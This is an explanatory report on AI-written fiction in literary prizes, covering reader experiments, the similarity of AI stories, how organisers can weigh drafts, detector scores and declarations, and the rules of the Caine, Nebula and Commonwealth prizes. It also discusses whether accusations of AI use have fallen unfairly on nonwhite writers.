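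*The New York Times* ran a much larger but less controlled test in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that more than 86,000 readers took the blind quiz and 54 per cent preferred the AI passages. An AI had chosen the human passages before writing its own versions, and a blogger who took the quiz objected in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that not all the human passages were especially good. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) pointed out that short, isolated passages don't need sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour human writers. The quiz does show that many readers don't dislike AI prose when they aren't told that an AI wrote it.

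### What a label changes

Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told 21 of the trained writers that they had preferred the AI-generated excerpts. After learning this, some lost confidence in their own taste, while others decided that the value of writing lay more in the process and intention behind it than in the quality of the prose.

Experimenters can isolate this effect by giving everyone the same text and varying only what they say about its author. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 such experiments, conducted with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling people that AI had written a text lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. People also gave lower ratings to writing they thought a person had produced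 with AI's help, mainly because it seemed less authentic. Marta, the invented writer with the ferry story, might therefore lose some readers' goodwill just by disclosing a light AI edit.

The researchers tried several ways to reduce the penalty, such as presenting the AI as more human or as a collaborator, but none worked reliably. The penalty is small, however. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the research, found no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories.

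A smaller experiment also found no clear penalty for an AI label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers saw the name of an invented American author, some saw Claude's name and the rest saw no author. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. The rating with Claude's name was about 4 per cent lower than with the human name, close to the figure in the larger study, but with so few readers the difference could easily be chance. Prejudice against AI does not easily explain the low rating for stories with no named author.

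The label had a much stronger effect on how much work readers thought the story had taken. They estimated about 148 minutes when they believed a person had written it and 6 minutes when they believed Claude had. Readers who assumed more work also tended to enjoy the story more. People sceptical of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was credited to Claude, but AI enthusiasts were not, a difference that doesn't show up in the averages.

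Readers don't always act on their stated opinions of AI writing. In an experiment described in Bowdoin's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), half the participants knew that AI had written a story, while the others believed it was by the author Jason Brown. Those who knew found it less authentic and evocative. Although 40 per cent of participants said they would pay less for AI work, both groups were willing to give up the same amount of their study payment to read the ending.

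Labels may have more influence when readers have to choose a winner. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with AI imitations. People chose the AI version more often when it was falsely labelled as human-written than when it was labelled correctly. The effect was equivalent to roughly 14 percentage points if choices were otherwise evenly split. Language models acting as judges showed a much larger bias, about 34 points on the same assumption. A prize that used a chatbot to rank entries would therefore need to hide any information about authorship from it.

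Prizes with anonymous entries already hide the author's name, but a juror may still suspect AI and mark a story down for it. Outside the jury, the accusation acts as a label, since many people first read "The Serpent in the Grove" or "The Blue Fighter" after hearing that a machine had probably written it. They may have judged the prose more harshly as a result. A penalty of around 6 per cent is too small to explain the mockery of Jamir Nazir's similes, although people in a public row may react more strongly than paid participants.

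### The same story many times over

An AI story can be good on its own and still closely resemble thousands of others. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) had four recent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, write 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of the same 11 words, all names, places or professions. The training texts do not explain this. The researchers could examine the later training data for just one model, and only about 4 per cent of those texts contained any of the 11 words.

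Models' overuse of certain character names is easy to fix. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a method that removed 95 per cent of this concentration across 20 models and 44,782 stories. But the plots still converged when the models had no outside material to start from. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found similar repetition in Chinese, with models repeatedly writing about a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

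The largest comparison of plots used stories of about the length that prizes ask for. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, took 10,272 human stories from published anthologies, had a language model work out a writing prompt for each, and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This produced 61,608 stories averaging almost 5,000 words. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about each story, for instance whether it jumps around in time. Several traits differed clearly:

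| Trait | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| Specific texts or authors named | 24% | 47% |
| Morally ambivalent main character | 38% | 59% |

No single trait is much use as evidence about a particular story. If 5 per cent of entries are AI-generated and a judge notices that a story always shows fear as a tightening chest, the probability that it is AI-generated rises to only about 10 per cent, based on the figures in the table. Plot and character traits are far more informative together. A classifier that used them and ignored style scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed AI stories and false alarms. Editing out clichés and purple prose barely reduced its success.

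In *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues also measured how unusual each story was compared with all the others. The human version was the most unusual of the six for 58 per cent of the prompts, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance. The comparison probably favours the human writers, since editors had already chosen their stories for publication, while the models wrote from one prompt. Pangram and Google supported the study with credits for using AI models.

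In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) had both people and software judge how similar stories were. They found the same pattern across ten models. The strongest models tended to write a generic story that resembled individual human stories fairly well, but their stories as a group lacked the variety of the human ones. Neither telling the models what to avoid nor making their word choice more random made much difference.

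Better material in the prompt can make AI stories less alike, however. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) gave a model an invented biography for each author and asked for the kind of fiction that receives prize nominations. The average similarity between stories fell from 0.682 with simple prompts to 0.580, on a scale where 1 means practically the same content. By this measure, the AI stories within a genre were on average more varied than the human ones, which contradicts the other studies. How similar AI stories are therefore depends on the prompt and the measure used. An entrant who supplies a real family history will probably get a less typical story than one who asks for something literary.

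A judge who reads only one of these stories can't see the repetition. A lighthouse keeper called Elias seems suspicious only when he turns up again in another story. If 5 per cent of the 7,806 entries for the 2026 Commonwealth prize were AI-generated and 20 first readers divided the entries equally, each would read about 20 AI-generated stories among 390 and might notice a pattern. If these stories advanced at the same rate as the others, the final judges would find only about one on the 25-story shortlist, with nothing to compare it with. The first readers are therefore best placed to notice repetition, but they have the least time for each story.

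Repetition can also make a competition duller as a whole, which judges can't take into account when they compare individual stories. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which help from AI made individual stories better but more alike. Each writer therefore has a reason to use AI, and a judge has a reason to prefer the result.

### How close the experiments come to a prize jury

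The trained writers in Chakrabarty's experiment are the closest match for a jury. They read carefully, agreed with each other to some extent and gave reasons. But they all lived in the United States, and those whose ages the researchers report were 25 to 35. The Commonwealth panel consists of established authors from several regions. The general readers resemble the book-buying public more than a jury. They earned about $15 an hour, and the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to explain their choices. A Commonwealth winner, by contrast, goes through several rounds of reading.

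The biggest difference is probably length. A 450-word excerpt is less than a seventh as long as "The Serpent in the Grove". Readers can judge the sentences in an excerpt, but not whether the story's ending follows from its beginning or whether a character changes convincingly. *StoryScope* found that human and AI stories differed most clearly in this kind of construction, but no human readers compared the quality of those stories. The preference for AI excerpts might therefore shrink or disappear over a whole story. It might also survive, since the models in the excerpt experiment are now two years old and their successors write much better.

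Readers in the experiments also chose between two texts, while a jury looks for one exceptional story among thousands. A model could win most of these comparisons by writing reliably well and still rarely produce the best entry. If human writers vary more in quality than models do, as they seem to in plot, they may write most of the best entries as well as most of the worst. Nobody has tested this with prize entries.

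Jurors also differ from the expert detectors. Russell's five readers knew they were looking for AI text, and half of what they read was AI-generated. A jury reads for quality, may meet one AI-generated story or none, and usually includes nobody who has passed a test of recognising AI text. A jury could combine its members' suspicions, as the study combined the five experts' votes, but this would help only if it had members who were good at recognising AI text.

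Shen Yang's entry in the 2023 competition in Jiangsu, which divided the judges, is still the closest anyone has come to a test with a real jury. A prize could run a proper test by taking stories shortlisted before ChatGPT's release, with the writers' consent, and mixing in new AI-generated ones. Experienced judges would read every story in full and choose a winner before the organisers asked them which ones were AI-generated.

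## How a prize can check who wrote a story

Few jurors can reliably recognise machine-written prose, so organisers also need other evidence of who wrote a story. The disputes so far have involved five kinds of evidence: the style of the text, a detector's score, the draft history, an interview with the author, and an admission. A draft history consists of the saved versions, file metadata, notes and emails that show how a text developed.

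### Evidence and outcomes

In the table, "organiser" means the organisation deciding the outcome used that kind of evidence, and "critics" means only outsiders are known to have used it. A dash means nobody is known to have done so.

| Case | Style | Detector score | Draft history | Interview | Admission of AI use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Short Story Prize, 2026 | Critics | Critics | Organiser | Organiser | None | Awards confirmed |
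| Caine Prize, 2026 | Critics | Critics | Organiser | Organiser | None | Award confirmed |
| Almadía novel prize, 2026 | Critics, probably organiser | Critics | Organiser | – | None | Award confirmed |
| Prix Goncourt, 2026 | Critics | Organiser | – | Organiser asked for an explanation | None before the decision | Novel removed from longlist |
| Les Éditions du Boréal (publisher), 2026 | Critics | Critics | Publisher | – | For research only | Publisher cut ties with the author |
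| *Harper's Bazaar* competition, 2026 | Critics | Critics | – | – | None | No known review |
| AlphaPolis web novel contest, 2025 | – | – | – | – | Yes | Awards kept, book cancelled |
| Migrant Writers of Singapore, 2024 | – | Organiser | – | – | None known | Whole list of winners recalled |
| Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | – | – | – | – | After the award | Award kept |
| Jiangsu science fiction competition, 2023 | One judge | – | – | – | To an organiser, before the vote | Second prize |

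All three prizes that examined drafts confirmed their winners. The drafts may have been convincing, or the organisers may have read them generously because they hoped to keep their winners. Three cases are too few to tell. Drafts can also count against an author. Boréal cut ties with Thélyson Orélien after finding AI tags in the metadata of some of his working documents, according to *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (Bossa, 2026).

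Both organisers that relied on detectors ruled against the writers. The Académie Goncourt cited several analyses by researchers and journalists, as Glorieux (2026) reports in *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations*, so it was relying on other people's tests. Orélien was then still compiling a file with his publishers to prove that he had written the book, according to Agence France-Presse's *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims* (2026). The Academy could have waited for the file, since its next list was not due for eleven days. Waiting might not have saved his place, because the working documents later counted against him at Boréal, but it would have given the Academy a better basis for its decision.

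An admission is usually the most reliable evidence, because hardly anyone would falsely claim to have used AI unless the prize was reserved for AI-written work. The three authors in the table who said that AI had written some of their text all kept their awards, and none of those competitions is known to have banned AI at the time. But a writer may admit to only part of what happened. Someone who admits using AI for research, for example, may also have used it to write sentences in the story.

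### What drafts can show

A Word file's dates and total editing time record activity on the file, but they don't show where the sentences came from. Suppose a prize's organizers ask Marta, the invented writer with the ferry story, for her drafts, and she sends a file with plausible dates and a long editing time. She could have spent those hours repairing a chatbot's draft. If she had instead written the story in a notebook and typed it up in an afternoon, the short editing time would make the file look suspicious.

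The dates recorded in a story's file can be wrong. Anyone can set a computer's clock back before saving a file, and honest writers can create misleading dates by accident. For example, copying a story into a new document makes three years of work seem to have begun last week.

An online word processor such as Google Docs keeps a fuller record. It saves the text repeatedly as the writer works and dates each version by the company's clock, so an examiner can see whether 3,000 words appeared all at once or built up over several weeks. But Marta may have dictated a passage that appears suddenly, or written it in a phone app. Gradual growth doesn't rule out a chatbot either. At 40 words a minute, Marta could retype a chatbot's 3,000-word story in 75 minutes, spread over five evenings.

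The wording of the drafts is usually more informative than their dates, because people change their minds as they write a story. They might cut a brother after the second draft, move the storm from the end to the beginning, or try four versions of one sentence. Marta could still fake such changes in a few minutes by giving a chatbot the finished story and asking for a clumsier early version with gaps and a different ending. No prize is known to have tested whether its examiners could spot a draft faked this way.

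Copies that other people hold are harder to fake, but they don't always show who wrote a story either. If Marta emailed her writing group a draft in April and a chatbot wrote it, the email only proves that the story existed in April. A copy's date alone can show who wrote the story only if the copy is older than the chatbots that could have written it.

An interview can make drafts more useful. An examiner might pick a change between two versions and ask Marta why she made it, which is harder to prepare for than a question about her inspiration. However, someone who has spent two weeks repairing a chatbot's draft knows the story well and may give excellent answers. An honest author may answer poorly because she has forgotten her reasons, is nervous or is being interviewed in a second language.

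Many honest writers would have few drafts to send. Some save each version over the last, some write by hand and throw the pages away, and others lose a laptop. A prize could reduce this problem by telling entrants in its rules to keep their drafts. This would also give cheats time to fake some, but they would have to do so before knowing whether they had won.

Organisers could also ask every shortlisted writer for drafts before choosing a winner. Asking everyone would avoid implying that any one writer is under suspicion, and a short deadline would leave little time to fake drafts. A writer who is first asked during a month-long review would have much longer to fake them.

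### Combining drafts with a detector's score

Drafts and detector scores rarely settle a case alone, so an organiser has to weigh them together, which is easiest to do with odds. Suppose again that 5 per cent of stories are AI-generated and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them. The odds that a flagged story is AI-generated are 500 to 1 if the detector's false positive rate is 1 in 10,000, but only 5 to 1 if the rate is 1 in 100.

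The author of a flagged story now sends a set of drafts. The organiser has to estimate how often an honest writer could produce drafts like these and how often someone with an AI-generated story could. If 80 per cent of honest writers could do so, but only 4 per cent of the others, the drafts are 20 times likelier under human authorship. The organiser then divides the odds by 20:

new odds of AI = old odds of AI ÷ how many times likelier the drafts are under human authorship

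If the odds that a story is AI-generated start at 500 to 1, they fall to 25 to 1, and the story is still 96 per cent likely to be AI-generated. If they start at 5 to 1, they fall to 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, and the story is probably human-written, even though the score and the drafts are the same in both cases.

The probability that the story is AI-generated depends on the detector's true error rate for this kind of story and on how hard the drafts would be to fake. The table gives this probability for several values of each.

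| How many times likelier the drafts are under human authorship | False positive rate 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0% | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 71.4% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

If the detector's false positive rate really is 1 in 10,000, a flagged story is probably AI-generated even if the entrant has drafts that a person who wrote the story would be 100 times more likely to have than one who used AI. An organiser who accepts the drafts as proof should therefore be able to explain why they would be extremely hard to fake, or why the detector is probably less accurate on such stories than advertised for stories on average.

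The same reasoning counts heavily against writers who have no drafts. On the assumptions above, 20 per cent of honest writers and 96 per cent of those who submitted AI-generated stories could not produce convincing drafts. A missing set of drafts is therefore 4.8 times as likely if the story is AI-generated, which raises the odds that it is from 5:1 to 24:1. One in five honest writers who were falsely flagged would face those odds, perhaps only because they had deleted old files.

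The calculation also assumes that the drafts and the detector's score are independent evidence. An examiner should therefore not count a draft's chatbot-like prose against the author, because the score may already reflect it.

All these figures are invented, and nobody has published the ones needed to apply the calculation to a real author. A prize could measure how hard drafts are to fake by asking some volunteers for real drafts and others for drafts faked with a chatbot. If its examiner accepted 80 per cent of the real sets and 40 per cent of the fakes, real drafts would be only twice as likely as fakes to pass.

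### Declarations at the Caine Prize

The easiest check is to ask publishers and writers about AI use. For the 2027 Caine Prize, which was due to open for submissions on 23 November 2026, publishers have to make an AI declaration for every story they submit, and each shortlisted writer has to make one too. Under the earlier terms in the prize's *How to Enter*, publishers and writers agreed to the general conditions by submitting a story, and shortlisted writers received separate terms.

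A declaration mainly catches people who are willing to tell the truth, including those who didn't know that a chatbot's edits mattered. Someone determined to cheat can sign it anyway. A publisher may also sign in good faith without knowing how the author worked, as Boréal discovered with the early history of Orélien's manuscript. But if an organiser later finds that a declaration was false, they can withdraw the award for that reason without proving exactly how much AI wrote.

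Signing takes honest writers little time, but a vague form puts them at risk. If it asks only whether Marta "used AI", she has to decide whether to mention a spelling checker, a machine translation of one source or the ferry's name. A separate question about each would protect her better than a single box to tick.

According to the Caine Prize statement, judges will also receive guidance on assessing and raising concerns about AI, and the prize will publish its process for reviewing those concerns. The prize has drawn up an AI use policy as well. The guidance could help judges report a suspicion before the winner is announced, when the organisers can question the author privately. It could also lead judges to suspect AI because of ordinary stylistic features, such as three adjectives in a row. To limit this, the organisers could tell judges to report a concern separately and score the story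 as if they had none.

Publishing the process would help an accused writer, though it wouldn't detect AI-generated stories. In 2026 the trustees used a "risk management framework" that outsiders have not seen. If the steps were public, a writer could prepare the right files in advance, and critics could check whether the trustees had followed their own rules.

### Disqualification at the Nebula Awards

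The Nebula Awards, presented by the American science fiction and fantasy writers' association SFWA, have a much stricter rule. In December 2025, SFWA announced that works "wholly written" with a language model were ineligible. Authors who had used one in any other way would have to disclose it, and voters would see the details on the final ballot. According to Friedman's *Nebula Awards prohibit LLM use at any point during the writing process*, members were outraged that AI-assisted work could qualify at all. SFWA quickly changed the rule.

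The new version, which SFWA (2025) published beside the old one, excludes works that a language model wrote "either wholly or partially". Authors must still disclose any use of a language model during the writing process when they accept a nomination, but SFWA then disqualifies the work. The original rule gave voters information and let honest authors stay on the ballot. The new rule may deter people from using AI, but it gives those who have already used it a strong reason to hide the fact, because they are certain to lose the nomination if they disclose it and otherwise lose it only if somebody finds out.

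SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026) gives examples of how the rule applies. Authors disqualify a work if they use generative AI to create any draft language, change the tone or style, rewrite a passage for consistency, or supply text to paste into a draft. SFWA generally accepts spellcheckers, rule-based editing software and database searches. It also accepts accessibility tools if they don't do any of the forbidden things.

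Marta would clearly lose her eligibility if she let a chatbot tighten her draft. She might also lose it for brainstorming the ferry's name with one, since the rule covers use "at any point during the writing process", though its examples don't mention brainstorming. A writer who dictates because of a disability would be safe with software that only transcribes. If the software also used a language model to tidy the sentences, the writer might break the rule without realising it. SFWA plans to publish a guide to common writing tools that contain language models and explain how to turn those features off. This would help honest authors more than a stricter rule would.

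SFWA concedes that it cannot always tell whether an author used a language model, and it relies on authors' good-faith statements. An author who disagrees with a ruling by the awards commissioner can appeal to a rules committee and then to SFWA's board. None of the literary prizes that confirmed their winners in 2026 is known to have had such a procedure when the accusation came.

A prize could limit the percentage of AI-generated text instead of banning every use. Kill Zone Blog (2026), a website for thriller writers, quotes a model contract clause from the Authors Guild that requires authors to disclose any AI-generated text in a manuscript and limits it to either a trivial ("de minimis") amount or 5 per cent. In a 3,000-word story, 5 per cent would be 150 words, enough for the whole final paragraph. The limit would not disqualify an author for one AI-generated sentence, but a prize could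 not enforce it with Pangram, which correctly classified only about two thirds of mixed texts in the company's tests.

An entrant could also offer a certificate that a person wrote the story. But many certification schemes rely on the author's own declaration, as Bartz points out in *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?*, and the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark does not require a detector test.

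### More time for the Commonwealth prize

The Commonwealth Foundation has not yet announced new rules. Because it is still reviewing the old ones, the 2027 competition will open in January, not in the autumn as writers had expected. Ilo found no clause in the 2026 rules that restricted language models, although other reports described the rules differently. A clear clause would at least let honest entrants know what they were promising.

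The delay alone does not reveal who wrote a story, and it inconveniences writers. The prize accepts only stories that have not been published anywhere except on a personal website, so anyone who has saved a story for it must either wait longer to publish it in a magazine or give up on the prize. The delay is still better than opening on time with rules that the Foundation might have to change halfway through.

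Translation will be one of the harder questions. The Commonwealth Foundation says on its prize page that it accepts stories translated into English from any language and pays extra prize money to the translator of a winning story. It also takes entries in twelve languages other than English, including Swahili and Tamil, and has the best of them translated for the longlist. Yoruba is not one of the twelve, so a total ban on AI would exclude a writer who composed a story in Yoruba and could neither translate it nor afford a human translator. If the Foundation allowed machine translation, a detector might flag the English text even though a person had composed the story. The Foundation would have to test the original as well, and published error rates are less certain for many languages than for English.

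The Foundation does not currently run entries through any AI system. In June, Farook mentioned talks with other organisations about detectors, and this may change after those talks.

### Screening with software

The Goncourt came closest to screening in 2026. All eight novels on its second list went through Pangram 4, an unprecedented precaution, according to RTL. Such a test could catch a novel that an ordinary chatbot had mostly written, but it couldn't catch a few AI-written pages. Pangram 4's threshold for a human text is 90 per cent, so an 80,000-word novel could contain 8,000 words labelled AI-generated and still pass. After the screening, Philippe Jaenada admitted that he had used AI in his winning novel.

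The choice of detector matters a great deal. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a test of five detectors on ten Guild articles, all from 2022 or earlier. Sidekicker.ai attributed between 71 and 100 per cent of each article to AI. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5 to 76 per cent, including 66 per cent for an obituary of the American writer Joan Didion. Grammarly's highest score was 9 per cent, Originality.ai's was 1 per cent, and Pangram gave every article a score of zero.

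The Guild's test is good evidence against the two worst detectors but weak evidence that the others work. A detector with no false positives on ten articles could still have a false positive rate as high as 26 per cent. The Guild also tested only human writing, so a program that labelled every text human would have scored perfectly.

The Guild's advice is more useful to prizes than its ranking. The Guild tells publishers never to rely on detectors alone, to disclose their method, to keep up with changes in accuracy, and to give authors a full opportunity to defend themselves. A prize that followed this advice would treat a detector's flag as a reason to ask for drafts. It would still miss disguised AI text that the detector passed, and honest authors whose stories were flagged would face an inquiry, ideally in private and before the announcement.

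The other obstacle is getting consent to run a story through a detector. The Authors Guild (2026) warned in April that uploading a copyrighted work to an AI system without permission may violate the author's copyright or right of privacy. The Guild was concerned about editors and agents summarising manuscripts with chatbots, but using a detector also sends the text to another company. A prize for published work should ask permission too, because a published story is still under copyright. SFWA also warns that many detectors carry security risks and pass more data to AI models.

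Organisers could use the entry form to ask for permission to upload a story, and state which detector they use, what the company stores and whether it may train on the text. But permission isn't entirely voluntary if writers who refuse cannot enter, or if the organisers treat a refusal as suspicious. Organisers could avoid the upload by running an open-source detector on their own computer, but in the tests by Jabarian and Imas, the open-source detector wrongly flagged far more human writing than Pangram did.

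Testing only the shortlist would reduce both problems. The Commonwealth prize would need permission from about 25 writers instead of nearly 8,000. Even with a false positive rate of 1 in 100, it would wrongly flag about one story every four years on average, compared with 78 in a single year if it tested every entry. The organisers could then ask any flagged writer for drafts before choosing the winners. But an AI-generated story might already have taken a human writer's place on the shortlist, and it would be difficult to work out which writer had missed out.

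## Who gets accused: race, world Englishes and the charge of a formula

If a prize tests every shortlisted story, nobody has to decide which writers look suspicious. In 2026 people outside the prizes usually decided, and most of the writers they accused came from Africa, Asia, the Caribbean or Latin America. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine trustees, told NPR that anyone who denies the bias is lying. "I'm not afraid to come out and say it is racism", she said. She said publishing has always been racist, and that people are now using a new technology to police "our humanity and intelligence".

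NPR said on 5 December that all the accused authors were nonwhite. Two days later, the journalist Afua Hirsch counted six scandals in eight months in *Protect Writers* (2026) and described everyone accused as Black or brown. Suyi Davies Okungbowa, a professor of creative writing, described the accused slightly differently in Literary Hub's *Whose Language?* (2026), as coming either from outside the Global North or from marginalised groups within it.

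### Were all the accused nonwhite?

NPR's statement may well be true of the three writers whose disputes its article describes. But at least nine writers, besides the winner of the *Harper's Bazaar* competition, have faced an accusation over prizewinning work since May.

| Writer | Background, as reported | Prize | Named by NPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simbarashe Kundizeza | Zimbabwe | Caine Prize | Yes |
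| Jamir Nazir | Trinidad and Tobago | Commonwealth, 2026 | Yes |
| Thélyson Orélien | Haiti and Canada | Prix du Roman Fnac | Yes |
| Sharon Aruparayil | India | Commonwealth, 2026 | No |
| John Edward DeMicoli | Malta | Commonwealth, 2026 | No |
| Chanel Sutherland | Saint Vincent and Canada | Commonwealth, 2025 | No |
| David Silva Rojas | Peru | Almadía novel prize | No |
| Larah Luna | Not reported | CBC Short Story Prize | No |
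| Adam Keith Johnston | Not reported | CBC Poetry Prize | No |

NPR's statement is wrong if DeMicoli is white, and NPR doesn't mention him. He comes from a European country and won the prize for Canada and Europe, and Pangram gave his story the same score as Nazir's, 100 per cent.

The last two writers, Luna and Johnston, won prizes from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC). David Gaertner describes their cases in *Defending the Human* (Trace & Address, 2026). On 27 November, the newsletter *Discordia Review* reported that Pangram rated Luna's story and Johnston's poem 100 per cent AI-generated, but the newsletter called its own evidence "circumstantial". Johnston denies using AI and has offered to cooperate with any review. He says the poem grew out of his mother's death, so he has had to talk about his grief in public to defend it. Luna has not responded publicly, which is not an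 admission. The CBC bans AI-generated entries but had not announced a review by 7 December.

Nationality is a poor guide to race, so the table supports "most" but not "all", and can't give a percentage. The same pattern appeared in commercial publishing, where Jerry Falade, Mia Ballard and HM Wolfe faced accusations over novels. Okungbowa lists all three among accused writers who denied, to varying degrees, using AI-generated writing. Falade lost a $2 million deal and Ballard's publisher withdrew her book, but Wolfe's book went ahead.

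The eligibility rules explain part of the pattern. The Caine Prize is for African writers, and four of the Commonwealth prize's five regions lie outside Europe and North America. Anyone who tests the winners of these two prizes, whatever the motive, will mostly accuse nonwhite writers. The rules don't explain why these prizes received so much attention, or show whether the detector and the readers judged the stories fairly.

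### Does the software make more mistakes about some writers?

The claim that AI detectors are biased comes from a 2023 Stanford study that did not include Pangram, and later tests of Pangram have mostly found no such bias. Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?*, calls the claim "ludicrous" for current detectors. Chakrabarty, who led the experiments on readers' preferences, grew up in India and describes himself as a brown man. He knows of no research showing that the best detectors are racially biased. When he tested Kundizeza's 2018 story "A Way Out", Pangram rated it 100 per cent human, the same rating it gave the 2021 story that Vauhini Vara tested.

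Chakrabarty argues that a racist detector would flag most if not all African books. But a detector could flag far fewer and still be badly biased. If it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of stories by African writers and 0.01 per cent of everyone else's, an honest African writer would be 300 times as likely to be falsely accused as any other honest writer. Yet there would still be about a 47 per cent chance that it flagged none of the 25 earlier Caine winners.

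The good scores of earlier winners therefore rule out only a large bias, and are weaker evidence for some regions than others. The Caine winners and the roughly eleven African regional winners of the Commonwealth prize from 2012 to 2022 total 36 stories. If Pangram flagged none of them, its false positive rate for such stories is probably below about 8 per cent. There are only about eleven Caribbean winners from before ChatGPT, so the same result for them would show only that the rate is probably below about 24 per cent. Nazir's defenders could therefore accept the archive result and still argue that Pangram often misjudges Caribbean prose.

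Pangram has published a much larger test, on 25,996 student essays, and reports no false positives in any subgroup, including those defined by ethnicity and by whether the student was still learning English. The linguist Emily Bender finds this suspicious, because perfect results often mean that something is wrong with a test, such as the software having been trained on the same texts. That is possible, but zero false positives is not a strange result in itself. At the error rate the company reports for Pangram 4, one would expect about one false positive among that many essays, and none about a third of the time. A better objection is that the test used school essays, so its results may not apply to short stories.

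Some critics of Pangram have tried to discredit it by posting AI-generated texts that it labeled as human-written. Tipismana Urbano points out that these are false negatives, which are easy to produce and don't show that the software often mistakes human writing for AI output.

The Commonwealth Foundation could, with the writers' consent, test old unpublished entries from each region separately to look for smaller differences. A clearly higher false positive rate for the Caribbean than for Canada and Europe would be direct evidence of bias.

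### Who chooses what to test?

Even a perfect detector can produce unequal accusations if people test one group's stories more often. Suppose white and nonwhite writers each won prizes with 1,000 stories, and 50 in each group were AI-generated. If people tested 200 of the white writers' stories and 800 of the nonwhite writers' stories, they would find about 10 AI-generated stories in the first group and 40 in the second. Every accusation would be correct, but about 80 per cent of them would be against nonwhite writers.

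Earlier winners' good scores don't resolve this problem, because they only show how the software treats stories that somebody has chosen to test. Bender mainly objects to how people use such software. She writes that it can "clothe racism in a veneer of objectivity". Bias in choosing which stories to test is hard to see once the public has a percentage to look at.

In the Caine case, James Folta explains in Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026) that an editor at *The Atlantic* put the winning story into Pangram because of other recent disputes over prizes, and then asked Vara to look into it. By that account, the editor was checking a prize rather than singling out a writer. But an editor with the same worry could have tested the winner of any prize, and nobody outside the magazine knows how many others it tested. The choice of Kundizeza was fair if the magazine checked twenty winners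 and wrote about the only one that Pangram flagged, but Wakatama has a stronger case if it checked only an African prize.

Pangram's staff tested the whole Commonwealth archive, so they did not choose which of the prize's writers to test. The results brought DeMicoli under suspicion, but not Lisa-Anne Julien, the 2026 African winner. Most of the mockery was still about Nazir, and DeMicoli's identical score received far less attention. Nazir was the first of the winners to be accused and later won the overall prize, which may be enough to explain the difference.

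People disagree about whether racism played a part in the campaign against Orélien. A racist motive would be wrong whether or not the detector's score was correct. It would also be a good reason to distrust an accuser's choice of target, but it would not make the score incorrect.

A fair test would run every winning story from, say, a hundred prizes in 2026 through the same detector, Pangram. Researchers could then compare the writers it flagged with those whom people had publicly accused. If it flagged many white winners whom nobody had accused, the choice of targets was biased. If nearly all the flagged winners had already faced an accusation, it probably wasn't. Pangram also has records of which texts people submit, and a summary without names could show whether people test the winners of some prizes far more than others.

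Liz Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, sees unequal standards as well as unequal scrutiny. She quotes a publishing executive who tells the industry that "you use AI or you die", and notes that publishers can use it for marketing copy, rejection letters and help with editing manuscripts, while a writer whose prose merely resembles a chatbot's faces a public debate about integrity. The comparison is not exact, because rejection letters are not considered for literary prizes. It also shows a gap between companies and writers more clearly than one between white and Black writers. Showing a racial gap would require examples of white authors who faced similar evidence and kept their contracts.

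### When readers don't know the English

Readers can also make the mistake. English has many regional and formal varieties, often called world Englishes, and a reader in London or New York may take an unfamiliar one for AI-generated text. James O'Sullivan, in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, expects public accusations to harm people whose prose resembles a chatbot's for unrelated reasons, such as non-native speakers of English. He still believes the suspicion about Nazir's story is correct.

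The Global Voices essay on the Commonwealth case offers a possible Caribbean example. It connects the dashes in "The Serpent in the Grove" with the way Caribbean people speak, following long, winding thoughts before they reach the point. That could explain the dashes, but it fits the story's clipped lists of three less well. The essay also recounts the experience of a Trinidadian secondary school student whose teachers treat a faultless paper as AI-generated. She adds mistakes on purpose to get past the checker, then loses marks for them. The account is third-hand, but it shows how formal, correct English can itself arouse suspicion.

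Innocent Chizaram Ilo, who won the African regional prize in 2020, recognised the style of Nazir's story. In a passage quoted by Scroll.in, Ilo found it beautiful, if a bit overwritten and melodramatic, and was reminded of Arundhati Roy and Jamaica Kincaid. But Kevin Jared Hosein, one of the story's harshest critics, is from the same country as Nazir, so he can hardly have mistaken Trinidadian English for machine prose out of unfamiliarity, though he could still be wrong about who wrote the story.

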